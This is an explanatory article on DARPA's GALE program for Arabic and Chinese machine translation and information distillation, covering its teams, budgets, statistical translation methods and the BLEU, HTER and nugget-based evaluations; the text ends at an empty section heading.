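# DARPA's GALE program: machine translation and language exploitation, 2005 to 2011

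## What DARPA asked for and whom it hired

Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Defense Department that pays companies and universities to try to develop technology too risky for the armed services to buy. From late 2005, DARPA funded three teams, led by BBN Technologies, IBM and SRI International, to write software that would translate Arabic and Chinese speech and text into English, then search the English for the facts an officer or analyst wanted. Work continued until 2011. DARPA wanted translation to reach 95% accuracy within five years. The program's manager, Joseph Olive, said existing systems were 55% accurate for text and 35% for speech.

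### Too few linguists

DefenseTech's news item *DARPA* reported in March 2005 that the American military was still struggling to find Arabic speakers, three and a half years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Enlisted men and junior officers got very little language training. Hand-held translators such as the Phraselator could translate only the simplest exchanges.

Intelligence staffs had a related problem with the volume of material. DARPA told Congress in its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005), part of the yearly request for research money, that huge amounts of foreign broadcasts and newswire went unanalyzed because there were too few skilled foreign-language analysts. A slide in Olive's 2006 presentation, *Language Research at DARPA*, reports that in May 2005 a staff of ten at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was handling 5,000 Arabic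 documents a week with the help of an early machine translation system. The staff sent 300 of them for human translation.

DARPA was already paying for research on the problem through two programs. Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization (TIDES) dealt mainly with text. Its researchers worked on translating foreign material into English, finding documents on a topic, extracting names and the relations between them, and summarizing documents. Researchers in the other program, Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS), built software to transcribe broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings, partly to supply text for the TIDES tools. By February 2005 DARPA could report that TIDES had produced readable English from Arabic newswire, and that EARS had made the transcription of English broadcasts and conversations much faster and more accurate. But newswire is about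 the easiest material to work with, because professional journalists write it to a house style and it contains no background noise, dialect or slang.

### How a translation system of 2005 worked

The best research systems that came out of TIDES were statistical, with rules and probabilities drawn from examples of human translation rather than written by linguists. According to Olive, rule-based systems gave high quality but took a great deal of labor, and adding more rules did little to improve them. Researchers could easily set up a statistical system for a new language if they had enough text, he added, but its output got worse when the subject matter changed.

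Training used parallel text, which pairs sentences in one language with their translations in another. United Nations records supplied a large amount of it for both Arabic and Chinese. The first step was word alignment, or matching words with their translations. The software had no dictionary, so it started by treating every English word in a sentence pair as an equally likely match for every Arabic word. Across hundreds of thousands of pairs, certain words repeatedly appeared together. The software raised the probability of those matches, recalculated the rest accordingly, and repeated the process until the probabilities stabilized.

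It then extracted from the aligned sentences short runs of foreign words that matched consecutive English words. These runs are the "phrases" of phrase-based translation, the dominant method in 2005. Many are not grammatical phrases, since "of the" counts as well as "prime minister". The system stored the phrases and their translations in a table, with probabilities calculated by counting. If an Arabic phrase appeared 100 times in the training text and aligned with "security forces" in 60 of those cases, that translation got a probability of 0.6.

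A separate component, the language model, came from English text alone. It held the probability of each English word given the few words before it, and so rewarded output that read like English. To translate a new sentence, the software cut it into phrases from the table, tried various English versions in various orders, and gave each candidate a score of roughly this form:

score = w₁ × log(phrase probability) + w₂ × log(language-model probability) − w₃ × (amount of reordering) + …

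The candidate with the highest score became the translation. There were too many candidates to check them all, so the system built the English from left to right and dropped low-scoring beginnings as it went. Engineers set the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) by tuning the system on a held-back set of sentences.

That formula has no term for who did what to whom, and the method could badly mistranslate names. Olive showed a report of an assassination by the Al-Qaeda Jihad Organization in Mesopotamia, in the Iraqi city of Baquba. The machine translated the group's name as "to regulate Al Jihad base in the country" and placed the killing "in the city of penalty". "Al-Qaeda" means "the base", and the Arabic word for an organization also means regulating. Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, and without them "Baquba" has the same spelling as "with a penalty".

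Researchers tracked their progress with BLEU, an automatic score from IBM that dates from 2002. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the machine's output shares with one or more human reference translations. The calculation starts with four fractions: the share of the output's single words that also occur in a reference (p₁), and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃, p₄). Then:

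BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by printing only the words most likely to be correct. Researchers add up the counts over a whole test set, but one sentence can show the arithmetic. Take the reference "the security forces stopped her at the airport". If the machine's only error is to print "in" for "at", the fractions of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and BLEU is 0.59. If its only error is to print "hotel" for "airport", the fractions are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and BLEU is 0.84. The second output names the wrong place but scores much higher, because an error at the end of a sentence breaks fewer sequences than one in the middle.

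BLEU took almost no effort to run, so engineers could test a change to a system the same day. Olive called it a great tool for research when scores were between 20 and 50 out of 100, but he also thought it was insensitive to accuracy and comprehensibility, and biased toward statistical systems. DARPA chose a slower measure for GALE's targets, which counts the corrections a human editor has to make.

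### The solicitation of March 2005

DARPA published its call for proposals on March 18, 2005. The stated aim, in the words that DefenseTech quoted, was "eliminating the need for linguists and analysts". DARPA wanted three pieces of software, which it called engines:

- a transcription engine, to turn foreign speech into English text with 95% accuracy;
- a translation engine, to turn foreign text into English text with 95% accuracy;
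- a distillation engine, to extract key facts and deliver useful information as well as a human could.

The name "transcription engine" is slightly misleading, because the engine's output was to be English, so it also had to translate. "Distillation" was GALE's term for finding the relevant facts in many documents and reporting them without repetition.

The engines had to handle broadcast news, talk shows, newswire, newsgroups, weblogs and telephone conversations in English, Chinese and Arabic, with further "surprise" languages to follow. This was a much wider range than the clean news prose on which TIDES had done well. By the third year, according to a BBN report, the translation targets were newswire, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversation, and no longer included telephone conversations.

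Earlier work had served linguists and intelligence analysts, but Olive wanted GALE to serve commanders and their staffs in the operational military, who would not have the time or training to work out what a bad translation meant.

Olive's starting figures of 55% for text and 35% for speech define accuracy as one minus the number of corrections per word, so 55% means 45 corrections in every 100 words. Olive described output at this level as "triage quality", good enough for deciding which documents should go to a human translator. To reach 95%, the teams had to cut errors to a ninth of their starting level in translated text and a thirteenth in translated speech. DARPA set a target for each year, beginning with 75% for text and 65% for speech.

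The 95% target was open to doubt from the start. Bergstein (2006), reporting for the Associated Press, gave the goal as 90 to 95% by 2010 and noted that humans might not be that precise, given how often people mishear one another or read the same sentence differently. The date also slipped, and DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2010) still listed 95% as a target, now planned for fiscal year 2011.

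### One system in place of a chain

DARPA expected that closing the gap would take more than better individual components. Until then, researchers had usually run the steps in a chain, in which a speech recognizer produced a transcript, a translation system turned it into English, and a summarizer worked on the result. The weakness of a chain is that each step passes on only one answer. Suppose a recognizer gives three transcripts of a muffled sentence a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right, and the last two have the same English translation. A chain translates only the 40% transcript. A system that carries all three forward will prefer the translation shared by the other two, because their combined probability is 60%.

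In DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006), the whole problem is "viewed mathematically as a single system" that takes in foreign speech or text and produces English text and distilled information. Olive's rule was that there should be no intermediate decisions and that only the accuracy of the entire system counted. In an interview with AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, he gave examples of how one component could help another. Knowing the topic of a broadcast helps both to transcribe and to translate it. Software that recognizes names can stop the translator from rendering them as ordinary words, as had happened with Baquba, and grammatical analysis can distinguish the subject from the object.

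DARPA also wanted the components to run on a common software framework, the Unstructured Information Management Architecture, so that modules from different laboratories would work together and several translation engines could combine their output.

### The teams and their contracts

DARPA received 21 proposals, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Firms Continue GALE Work on Automated Translation*. It picked three, each from a large coalition led by one organization.

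SRI, a nonprofit research institute in California, called its team Nightingale. It mentioned 15 corporations and universities in an announcement in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *SRI International manages DARPA-funded project under GALE program* (2006). The Center for Intelligent Information Retrieval at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which was part of the team, listed thirteen members on its *GALE Project* page: SRI, Massachusetts, Columbia, New York University, Purdue, the University of Washington, the University of California San Diego, the International Computer Science Institute, RWTH Aachen in Germany, the IDIAP institute in Switzerland, Canada's National Research Council, and two companies, Fair Isaac and Systran. Systran was known for rule-based translation, so its presence fits Olive's wish to combine rules with statistics.

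BBN, a Massachusetts company with a long record in speech recognition, led a team named AGILE. According to Speech Technology's *DARPA Awards BBN Technologies $16 Million in Defense Funding*, BBN's partners came from universities in the United States and abroad. IBM ran its team, Rosetta, from its research center in Yorktown Heights, New York.

The contract with SRI shows how DARPA kept control over the teams. DARPA (2005) agreed to pay $13,905,178 for a first phase from November 14, 2005 to October 31, 2006, with options for four more year-long phases priced in advance at between $14.5 million and $15.2 million each. All five phases would cost $73,387,902, but DARPA could stop after any of them and committed only $8,679,000 at signing.

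IBM's award was also split into increments, with Defense Industry Daily reporting a first increment of $8.3 million out of $12.9 million. The published figures for BBN differ. Defense Industry Daily gave $9.5 million, while BBN announced $16.4 million in a release that ran in Military & Aerospace Electronics as *DARPA names BBN Technologies to build language translator* (2005). The smaller sum was probably also a first installment, since it is 58% of the larger one, and SRI and IBM each received a little over 60% of their money up front.

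Later awards were similar in size. BBN received $16 million for the second year, then $13 million and another $5 million in the third year, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*. IBM received $9.7 million to begin the fourth phase, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Rosetta By Any Other Name*.

Most of GALE's total budget can be added up from the yearly figures in DARPA's budget papers, which give no single total. The fiscal 2006 figure comes from the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007), where GALE shares a line with MADCAT, a program for translating captured paper documents. From fiscal 2007 GALE has its own line, first in the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008) and then in the 2010 paper.

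| Fiscal year | $ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 42.9 | GALE and MADCAT together |
| 2007 | 50.7 | past year |
| 2008 | 48.9 | estimate during the year |
| 2009 | 46.4 | actual |
| 2010 | 37.4 | estimate during the year |
| 2011 | 22.9 | request |

The budgets for the five years in which GALE had its own line add up to about $206 million. Adding the shared line for 2006 brings the total to about $249 million. That is a fair upper estimate for the six years if DARPA spent what it planned in the last two. The teams received less than the total because the money also paid for collecting training data and running the tests.

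DARPA warned at the outset that it would evaluate the teams each year and could then drop the weakest or shut the program down, Bergstein reported. The yearly options let it do so. The first test took place in June 2006, and the decision took about three months. Meanwhile, all three teams started the second year's work without knowing whether they would stay in the program. Olive and DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, then kept all three and made the targets harder. IBM and SRI were still in the program alongside BBN in its third year, according to Speech Technology. SRI's contract predates these decisions, so it sets the price of the last phases but doesn't show whether DARPA ever bought them.

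## The translation test: counting a human editor's corrections

BLEU was a poor basis for DARPA's yearly funding decisions because a score means little on its own. Comparing scores can show that one system is better than another, but an officer who learns that a system scored 0.40 doesn't know how much of a translation to trust.

Olive doubted even the comparisons. He showed an audience one sentence from each of two systems that had scored 0.51 and 0.34 in a 2005 test. In one sentence, the United States denied "what reports mentioned about the probability of its forces reduction in Afghanistan". The other was about the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency and how long weapons inspectors needed in Iraq, but had no main verb. Both are awkward but understandable. Olive asked which sentence came from which system, but his slide doesn't include the answer.

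Two sentences are weak evidence against a score calculated over a whole test set, but staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran GALE's translation tests, had the same concern. Przybocki, Sanders and Le of NIST wrote in *Edit Distance* that no automatic score had proved effective at showing how useful a translation would be to its reader. Counting corrections looked more promising because earlier studies had linked particular error rates to output that military personnel could use directly.

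Olive also considered a reading test, in which people answered questions about a translated text, but readers can make up for mistakes in the translation by guessing. He thought counting edits would be the better measure at accuracies of 90 to 95%.

### From reference to score

DARPA chose human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) as its measure. HTER starts from a reference translation, which the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania prepared in six steps. *A Quality Control Framework for Gold Standard Reference Translations* (Friedman, Lee and Strassel, 2008) describes the process. A translator whose stronger language was Arabic or Chinese wrote a draft, and a colleague stronger in English revised it. Three bilingual checkers then worked through it in turn, correcting errors, standardizing names and improving the English. Finally, someone who read only the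 English looked for anything doubtful. The first check took an average of 25 minutes for an Arabic document of 150 to 250 words. Where the original was ambiguous, the checkers added alternative translations so that a machine was not penalized for choosing either meaning.

An editor then compared the machine's output with the reference and corrected the output until it had the same meaning in understandable English, with as few changes as possible. The editor did not need to know Arabic or Chinese. In 2006 Snover, Dorr and colleagues, in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, argued that bilingual editors might be more accurate but would cost much more and probably take longer. Software then compared the output before and after editing:

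HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the reference

An insertion adds a word, a deletion removes one, and a substitution replaces one with another. A shift moves a run of words of any length to another place in the text. Each counts as one edit, and punctuation marks count as words. The formula uses the length of the original reference because, as Snover and colleagues noted, an editor could otherwise lower the error rate by writing a long correction.

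Finding the smallest number of edits is too slow once shifts are allowed. The software therefore tries different shifts and keeps the one that reduces the number of other edits the most. It repeats this until no shift helps, then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that remain.

Translation edit rate (TER) uses the same calculation without an editor, comparing the output directly with an existing reference. In an example from Snover and colleagues, the reference says Saudi Arabia denied a report in "the American New York Times". The machine wrote "the Saudis" instead of "Saudi Arabia", put "this week" in a different place and left out "American". That makes four edits against 13 reference words, a TER of 31%. An editor would only have to add "American", which gives an HTER of 8%.

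The linguist Mark Liberman worked through a longer case in Language Log's *HTER* (2008). The reference was about the arrest of three employees of a haulage firm for dumping chemical waste, and it added that nobody yet knew what the waste was. The machine's version began "Of the three officers arrested" and made "a freight industry" the party that was "still not clear" about the waste. The editor made these changes:

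| Edit | Change | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Of" and "the" at the start | 2 |
| Insertion | "of", "were", "but", "it", "that", "came" | 6 |
| Shift | "a freight industry" to follow "officers"; "is" to follow "the waste" | 2 |
| Substitution | none | 0 |

The reference has 32 words and two full stops, so 10 edits give an HTER of 10 ÷ 34, or 29.4%, and an accuracy of 70.6%. A stricter editor would have counted more errors, because this one accepted "officers" for employees and "a freight industry" for a haulage firm.

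### How far the editors agreed

Snover and colleagues checked the measure against human judgments of translation quality. GALE funded the work, and three of the five researchers were from BBN, which was about to take the GALE translation test. They used 100 Arabic sentences from a 2004 evaluation, each translated by two machine systems, a leading one and a weak one. Two judges had already rated each translation for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. Four editors corrected the output, with two assigned to each sentence. The researchers then calculated how closely each measure followed the judges' average rating, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

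| Measure | Correlation with the judges |
|---|---|
| TER, one reference | 0.39 |
| BLEU, four references | 0.39 |
| TER, four references | 0.54 |
| BLEU against the edited output | 0.58 |
| HTER | 0.63 |

The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.48, less strongly than HTER correlated with their average.

NIST ran two trials before the first official test. In one, five volunteers each edited three systems' translations of the same ten Arabic news reports. Their edits gave error rates of 25.1% to 27.9% for the best system and 41.4% to 50.7% for the worst. Good output leaves an editor fewer choices, so the measure was likely to become steadier as the systems improved. In the other trial, on Chinese news, edit counts correlated at 0.83 with careful judgments of meaning, compared with 0.76 for BLEU, a smaller advantage than Snover and colleagues found.

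For the official tests, LDC used professional editors and proofreaders, whom it trained and examined. Cieri, Strassel and colleagues report in *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics* that four of them worked on each system's output. Two edited it independently, mainly for meaning. The other two went over those versions, mainly to reduce the number of edits. For each segment, roughly a sentence, LDC kept the version with the lowest score.

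This procedure lowered scores considerably. *Rosetta* (Roukos 2006), a presentation by the head of IBM's team, gives an HTER of 21.2% for the team's newswire output after the first edit and 19.8% after the second. Keeping the lowest score for each segment reduced it to 16.5%. This rule suits a measure meant to find the fewest necessary edits, but it also favors edits that miss mistakes. When Snover and colleagues had other editors check the corrected sentences, the average error rate rose, because the first editors had tended to be lenient with the machine's output and had overlooked some mistakes.

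Roukos also described an experiment in which IBM's own editors scored 18 Arabic news reports that LDC had already scored. LDC's editors had found error rates of 19 to 21% for the three teams, while IBM's found 33 to 34%. The limit for text that year was 25%, so all three teams would have passed with LDC's editors and failed with IBM's. Both groups ranked the teams in the same order. HTER was therefore more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring their accuracy, but DARPA's pass marks depended on the accuracy measurements.

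### Targets and scores

The Phase 1 targets, 75% for text and 65% for speech, applied to averages. BBN scored 75.3% for Arabic text and 75.2% for Chinese, according to Bergstein. IBM did better in Arabic text and SRI in Mandarin. BBN beat the text target by at most 0.3 percentage points, far less than the differences between editors, so it could easily have failed with different editors.

IBM's average error rates for speech were within the 35% limit in both Arabic and Mandarin, but its rates for broadcast conversation (talk shows and interviews) were over it. In Arabic, the error rate was 29.2% for broadcast news and 35.6% for conversation, an average of 32.4%. In Mandarin, the rates were 32.4% and 37.1%, an average of just under 34.8%. The test had about the same amount of each kind of speech, so the lower error rates for news offset the higher ones for conversation.

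From the second year, DARPA closed this gap by requiring a set share of the material to reach the target. In Phase 2 that share was 90%. Suppose the target is 80% and a test has ten documents of equal length. One system scores 92% on eight of them and 60% on the other two. Its average is 85.6%, but it fails because only eight documents reached the target. Another system scores 81% on nine documents and 70% on the tenth. It passes with an average of 79.9%. The second system is more useful to a commander who can't read the original and can't tell which translations are bad.

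| Phase | Material | Target accuracy | BBN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2006) | Arabic text | 75% on average | 75.3% |
| 1 | Chinese text | 75% on average | 75.2% |
| 1 | Arabic speech | 65% on average | 69.4% |
| 1 | Chinese speech | 65% on average | 67.1% |
| 3 (2008) | Arabic speech | 85% on 85% of material | passed in news and conversation |
| 3 | Chinese speech | 80% on 80% of material | came close in both |

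The Phase 2 target for newswire was 80% in Arabic and 75% in Chinese. Liberman called the Chinese results disappointing, since all three teams did worse against the lower Chinese target than against the Arabic one. Speech Technology reported that BBN had met its goals for newswire and broadcast news in the first two years, but didn't distinguish between the languages. That may be true only of Arabic, since BBN received separate money in 2008 to reach its Mandarin targets.

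The Phase 3 speech targets also come from Speech Technology, and the results come from BBN's own report, *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III* (Makhoul, 2010). BBN reported the best results of any team in both languages. It passed in all four Arabic genres, including newswire and web text, but in Chinese it passed only in web text. Web text is normally harder to translate than newswire, so DARPA had probably set a lower target for it.

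LDC's figures suggest how much harder the new rule was. *Identifying Common Challenges for Human and Machine Translation* (Friedman and Strassel, 2008) gives average error rates for about 250 Chinese test documents, combining the GALE systems. The rates were 23.5% for newswire, 25.9% for broadcast news, 27.7% for web text and 33.1% for broadcast conversation. The paper doesn't name the phase, so these rates can't be compared directly with a target. But newswire's error rate is equivalent to 76.5% accuracy, which would have met a 75% target for the average. Newswire scores had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across documents. If they followed a bell curve, only about six documents in ten reached 75%. For nine in ten to reach it, the average would have had to be about 83%.

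### Why Chinese lagged

BBN's first scores for Arabic and Chinese text were almost the same, so the gap opened later, as Arabic improved faster. Speech recognition errors can't fully explain the gap, because BBN also missed its Phase 3 target for Chinese newswire, which involves no speech.

Part of the trouble is that written Chinese has no spaces between words and no capital letters to mark names, and the characters in names also have ordinary meanings. Liberman gave an example from Google's translator, which used similar statistical methods. In a report on an earthquake, it translated Shuangliu airport as "Double" and the town of Qingchuan as "Green". It translated both names correctly when they stood alone, but not when quotation marks or a number appeared next to them.

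Grammar adds to the problem. Chinese sentences often have no stated subject, and Chinese verbs, unlike Arabic verbs, don't change to show who is acting. English needs a subject, so the software has to infer one from context.

After Phase 3, BBN examined the documents that had failed and concluded that Chinese was significantly harder to translate into English than Arabic. BBN also reported that human translators had been less accurate in Chinese, though Makhoul gives no figures for them. Their lower accuracy suggests that the shortfall was due more to the language than to BBN's software. BBN planned to put special effort into Chinese in Phase 4.

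Friedman and Strassel found that human translators, like machines, made the most errors in broadcast conversation. In 77% of the Chinese conversation files, speakers talked over one another. Human drafts still needed far less correction than machine output. LDC's checkers changed about 2.5 words per 100 in conversation and fewer than one per 100 in newswire, although these counts can't be compared exactly with HTER scores.

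### The figure at the end

NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* (2010) lists tests only for 2006, 2007 and 2008. In its February 2011 budget paper, DARPA no longer mentioned its 95% target for that year. It planned instead for translation accuracy "that exceeds human performance", and gave no scores.

Boland reported in *Fighting Words* that by the end of the program, the error rate for "unstructured audio" in Arabic had fallen from 35% to 10%, with similar numbers in Chinese. The figures come from an interview with Bonnie Dorr, who was then the DARPA manager responsible for GALE and had helped test HTER in 2006.

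Dorr's comparison probably runs from the first test to the last, which would leave out the first year's progress. An error rate of 35% was the limit for speech in Phase 1, and it is close to the 35.6% IBM scored that year on Arabic conversation, which LDC described as "unstructured audio". But Olive's starting estimate for speech was 35% accuracy, or 65% error, so it's also possible that somebody mistook 35% accuracy for 35% error.

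Whichever is right, a 10% error rate means 90% accuracy and twice as many errors as the original goal allowed. Boland doesn't say which team achieved it, or whether it was an average or a level that most documents reached. The claim about Chinese is harder to accept without more detail. The average error rate for Chinese conversation in LDC's 2008 figures was 33%, so the systems would have had to cut errors by more than two-thirds in about three years.

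### Objections and later use

HTER was expensive. Cieri and colleagues put editors' pay at $15 to $20 an hour and experienced editors' speed at seven or more words a minute. At seven words a minute, a single edit of 100,000 words takes about 240 hours and costs $3,600 to $4,800, and each system's output went through several edits. Snover and colleagues accepted that this ruled out HTER for everyday development and recommended TER instead, because TER with four references had a correlation of 0.79 with HTER.

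A more serious objection is that the measure counts every edit equally. In Olive's report of the killing in Baquba, changing "penalty" to the name of the city is one edit, and so is changing "the" to "your". Roukos showed a translated news report from China with an error rate of 15.3%. The original was about two types of hybrid bus that had passed official tests. The translation called the buses "the Al-Hajeen", an untranslated Arabic word, and left out that they had passed. Olive's slides list a weighted version of the measure, which could have counted such errors more heavily, but GALE's tests used the simple count. DARPA did look for a check on meaning, and by fiscal 2009 researchers were designing ways to test whether the English kept the who, what, where, when and why of a sentence, according to the agency's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2010).

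In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues questioned the evidence for HTER. The 2006 study had covered one language pair and two systems at opposite ends of the quality range, which can exaggerate a correlation. Its editors had also learned how to keep HTER low, which gave HTER an advantage over BLEU when both used the edited text. Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison with 131 systems and nine language pairs, none involving Arabic or Chinese. At least 15 people rated each translation, and the editors had no coaching.

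BLEU calculated against the edited text did significantly better than HTER for German and French into English, with no significant difference for the other seven language pairs. The retest therefore gives no reason to prefer HTER's formula, but strongly supports using an editor. HTER's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.78, while those of TER, which uses no editor, ranged from 0.04 to 0.51.

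HTER remained in use after GALE ended, and NIST still had editors correct output for BOLT, DARPA's next translation program. NIST also used test material from GALE's second phase in its 2008 and 2010 evaluations of automatic measures, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *GALE MetricsMaTr 2008 and 2010 Evaluation data*. By 2016 HTER was the usual standard in quality estimation, where software predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. Graham and colleagues found that the ranking of such systems changed when they replaced HTER with people's direct ratings of meaning, and they recommended that the field switch to those ratings.

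## The distillation test and the systems put into use

Distillation had its own test, run for DARPA by the defense company BAE Systems, because counting an editor's corrections measured only how well a system translated a document. The count didn't measure whether software had picked the right documents out of a large collection, or found the facts in them that an analyst needed.

Users put questions to a distillation engine by filling in the blanks of a template. Olive gave examples such as "produce a biography of [person]", "find statements made by or attributed to [person] on [topic(s)]" and "describe outbreaks of [disease] in [region]". Because each template called for a particular kind of fact, the task was easier than answering any question a user might think of. *GALE Phase 1 Distillation Training* (Babko-Malaya, Chen and colleagues, 2007), a release of practice material, has 248 queries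 on ten templates. Phase 2 had 17 templates.

The first test, in 2006, used about 600,000 documents in Arabic, Chinese and English, according to Bergstein. One task was to say how Israel had reacted to the Hamas election victory, and another was to describe attacks in Kuwait. For the second, BBN's software answered that since January 10, 2005, police had clashed with Muslim fundamentalists, killing eight and arresting scores of others. The answer is in clear English but mostly about what the police did. To score it, somebody had to decide how many facts it contained and how many of them an analyst would want.

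### Turning answers into countable facts

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Task Specification for Distillation Training Data* (2007) describes how annotators built example answers. They searched for relevant documents and marked the passages that answered the query, which GALE called snippets. They then split each snippet into nuggets, each stating one fact.

One query asked where Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister under Saddam Hussein, had been and when. A snippet announced his four-day visit to Italy and the Vatican, during which he would meet the Pope. The annotators got six nuggets from it: his job, the trip to Italy, the trip to the Vatican, the length of the trip, the meeting, and the fact that the meeting would take place during the visit. If they weren't sure that a fact was relevant, they kept it.

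Next they grouped nuggets with the same meaning into "nugs". A nugget could join a group even if it was less precise than the others, so "Tariq Aziz will travel to Italy" went with "Tariq Aziz will travel to Rome". The lead annotators for the three languages then met and merged matching groups across documents and languages. In an example about the United Nations oil-for-food program, six news reports said in different words that Iraq could sell oil, and these counted as one fact. BAE's judges then weighted each fact by its relevance to the query, so mentioning Aziz's job in an answer about his travels could earn less credit.

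Scores also depended on how finely the annotators divided a sentence. Babko-Malaya, Hunter and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Document Citations in Phase 2 GALE Distillation*, gave the example of a report on the killing of a UN policeman in Kosovo. The killing happened late on a Sunday, on the motorway between Leposavic and Mitrovica, some 55 kilometers north of Pristina. Annotators counted the killing, the time and the place as three nuggets. Splitting the place into three would have counted the location as three facts and the killing as one. Babko-Malaya (2008), in *Annotation of Nuggets and Relevance in GALE Distillation Evaluation*, reported high agreement between annotators who worked under the Phase 2 rules.

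### Comparing the machine with a person

DARPA set its distillation targets as a percentage of human performance. In Olive's original plan, bilingual people and the software would receive the same documents and questions. The people would have ordinary search engines and "ample but finite time". The machine's score would be:

score = (relevant facts − irrelevant facts) ÷ facts the person listed

If the machine finds 14 relevant facts and 4 irrelevant ones, while the person lists 20, the score is (14 − 4) ÷ 20, or 50%, which was the target for the first year. DARPA wanted distillation to do better than people within five years.

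This formula treats the person's list as the full answer. If the person runs out of time and lists only 10 facts, the same machine output scores 100%.

By Phase 2, BAE was using a method that avoided this problem. It pooled the facts that all the people and machines had found, and scored everyone against the pool. Recall was the share of the pooled facts that an answer contained, weighted by relevance. Precision was the share of the answer that was relevant and not repeated. BAE combined them into an F-value, which is high only if both are high:

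F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the judges give the killing in Kosovo a weight of 1 and its time and place 0.5 each, for a total of 2 points. A system reports the killing, leaves out the time, and gives the place only as "in Kosovo", which earns half credit. It scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 points, a recall of 62.5%. Because the location is only half relevant, it also adds 0.25 points of error. Precision is 1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 0.25), or 83%, and F is 0.71. If the system reports the killing twice, the repeat adds 1 point of error, and F falls to 0.56.

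BAE then divided the machine's score by the average score of the two or three people who had answered the same query.

### Why citations counted

BAE's annotators had to check the source documents anyway. In about 30% of cases, a snippet didn't contain enough information to show whether it was relevant. For example, one query asked where the American official Robert Zoellick had been in November 2005, and a system answered that he "was in China" but gave no date.

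Mistranslations were another reason to check. Babko-Malaya and colleagues imagined a report that 300 people had visited a town, which a machine mistranslated as people visiting 300 towns. Without a check, the error would have entered the pool of correct facts, and other systems would have lost points for omitting it.

BAE also doubted the value of information without a source, so it made citations part of the final score. Annotators judged how well each cited document supported a fact, and BAE calculated an F-value for the citations. It then multiplied the recall credit for each fact by the square root of that value. If one participant correctly cited a document and another didn't, the second participant's citation recall fell.

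This could favor machines, because they could search far more documents and had to report alternative sources, while people gave only the document that supported their answer. Suppose five documents support a fact. A person who reports the fact and cites one of them has perfect precision but a citation recall of 20%, which gives an F-value of 0.33 and keeps 58% of the credit for the fact. A machine that reports the same fact and correctly cites four of the five keeps 94%.

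The actual effect was smaller. BAE compared scores with and without citations for 39 combinations of participant and source type. Including citations raised eight scores and lowered one.

### Results by phase

Bergstein gave no distillation scores for Phase 1, so it's unclear whether any team reached 50%. For Phase 2, Babko-Malaya and colleagues published the machines' average results as a fraction of the human results, where 1 means that machines and people did equally well.

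| Source material | Facts alone (F-value) | Supporting documents found (recall) | Final score with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Web text | 0.78 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Broadcast news | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Broadcast conversation | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Arabic | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.61 |

Machines found more supporting documents than people did in web text and in Arabic, but their final scores were lower in every row. Broadcast conversation was the worst genre by far, as it was in the translation test. Translation errors can't fully explain the gap, because the machines reached only 59% of the human score on English sources, which needed no translation. The averages combine all the systems, so the best team may have done considerably better.

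BBN passed all its distillation targets in Phase 3, according to Makhoul, but by then the task had changed. BBN built one new system to answer specific questions from a particular document, and another to find the "5 Ws" of a sentence (who, what, when, where and why). *Classification-Based Strategies for Combining Multiple 5-W Question Answering Systems* (Yaman, Hakkani-Tur and colleagues, 2009) also describes the 5 Ws as GALE's distillation task for the third year. Neither task required software to search a large collection or to remove repetition across documents, and BBN had helped to define the 5W task. Because the Phase 3 problem was narrower, BBN's pass can't be read as progress from the Phase 2 ratios.

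The 5W task tested whether a translation kept the basic meaning of a sentence. Researchers on SRI's team studied it in Chinese. *Who, What, When, Where, Why* (Parton, McKeown and colleagues, 2009) gives an English example, "President Obama met President Sarkozy in Paris on Tuesday to discuss the economic crisis." "Who" is Obama, and "what" is that he met Sarkozy. The rest of the sentence supplies the time, the place and the reason.

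Parton and colleagues ran their English software on both human and machine translations of the same Chinese sentences, and also tried analyzing the Chinese before translating the answers. The best system that relied on machine translation did 19% worse than the best one working from human translations. Agreement among the people judging the answers was only 0.42 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.83 after the researchers clarified the rules and the judges revised their decisions.

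Results from the last two phases are hard to find. According to a reviewer, the program's own book, the *Handbook of Natural Language Processing and Machine Translation* (edited by Olive, Christianson and McCary), describes the program as it stood at the end of the third year. *Identifying Nuggets of Information in GALE Distillation Evaluation* (Babko-Malaya, Milette and colleagues, 2012) describes software that identified nuggets automatically after people had judged which snippets were relevant. The software was for open-ended questions, so at least one later test probably went back to something like the original task.

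### Did GALE beat people, or Google?

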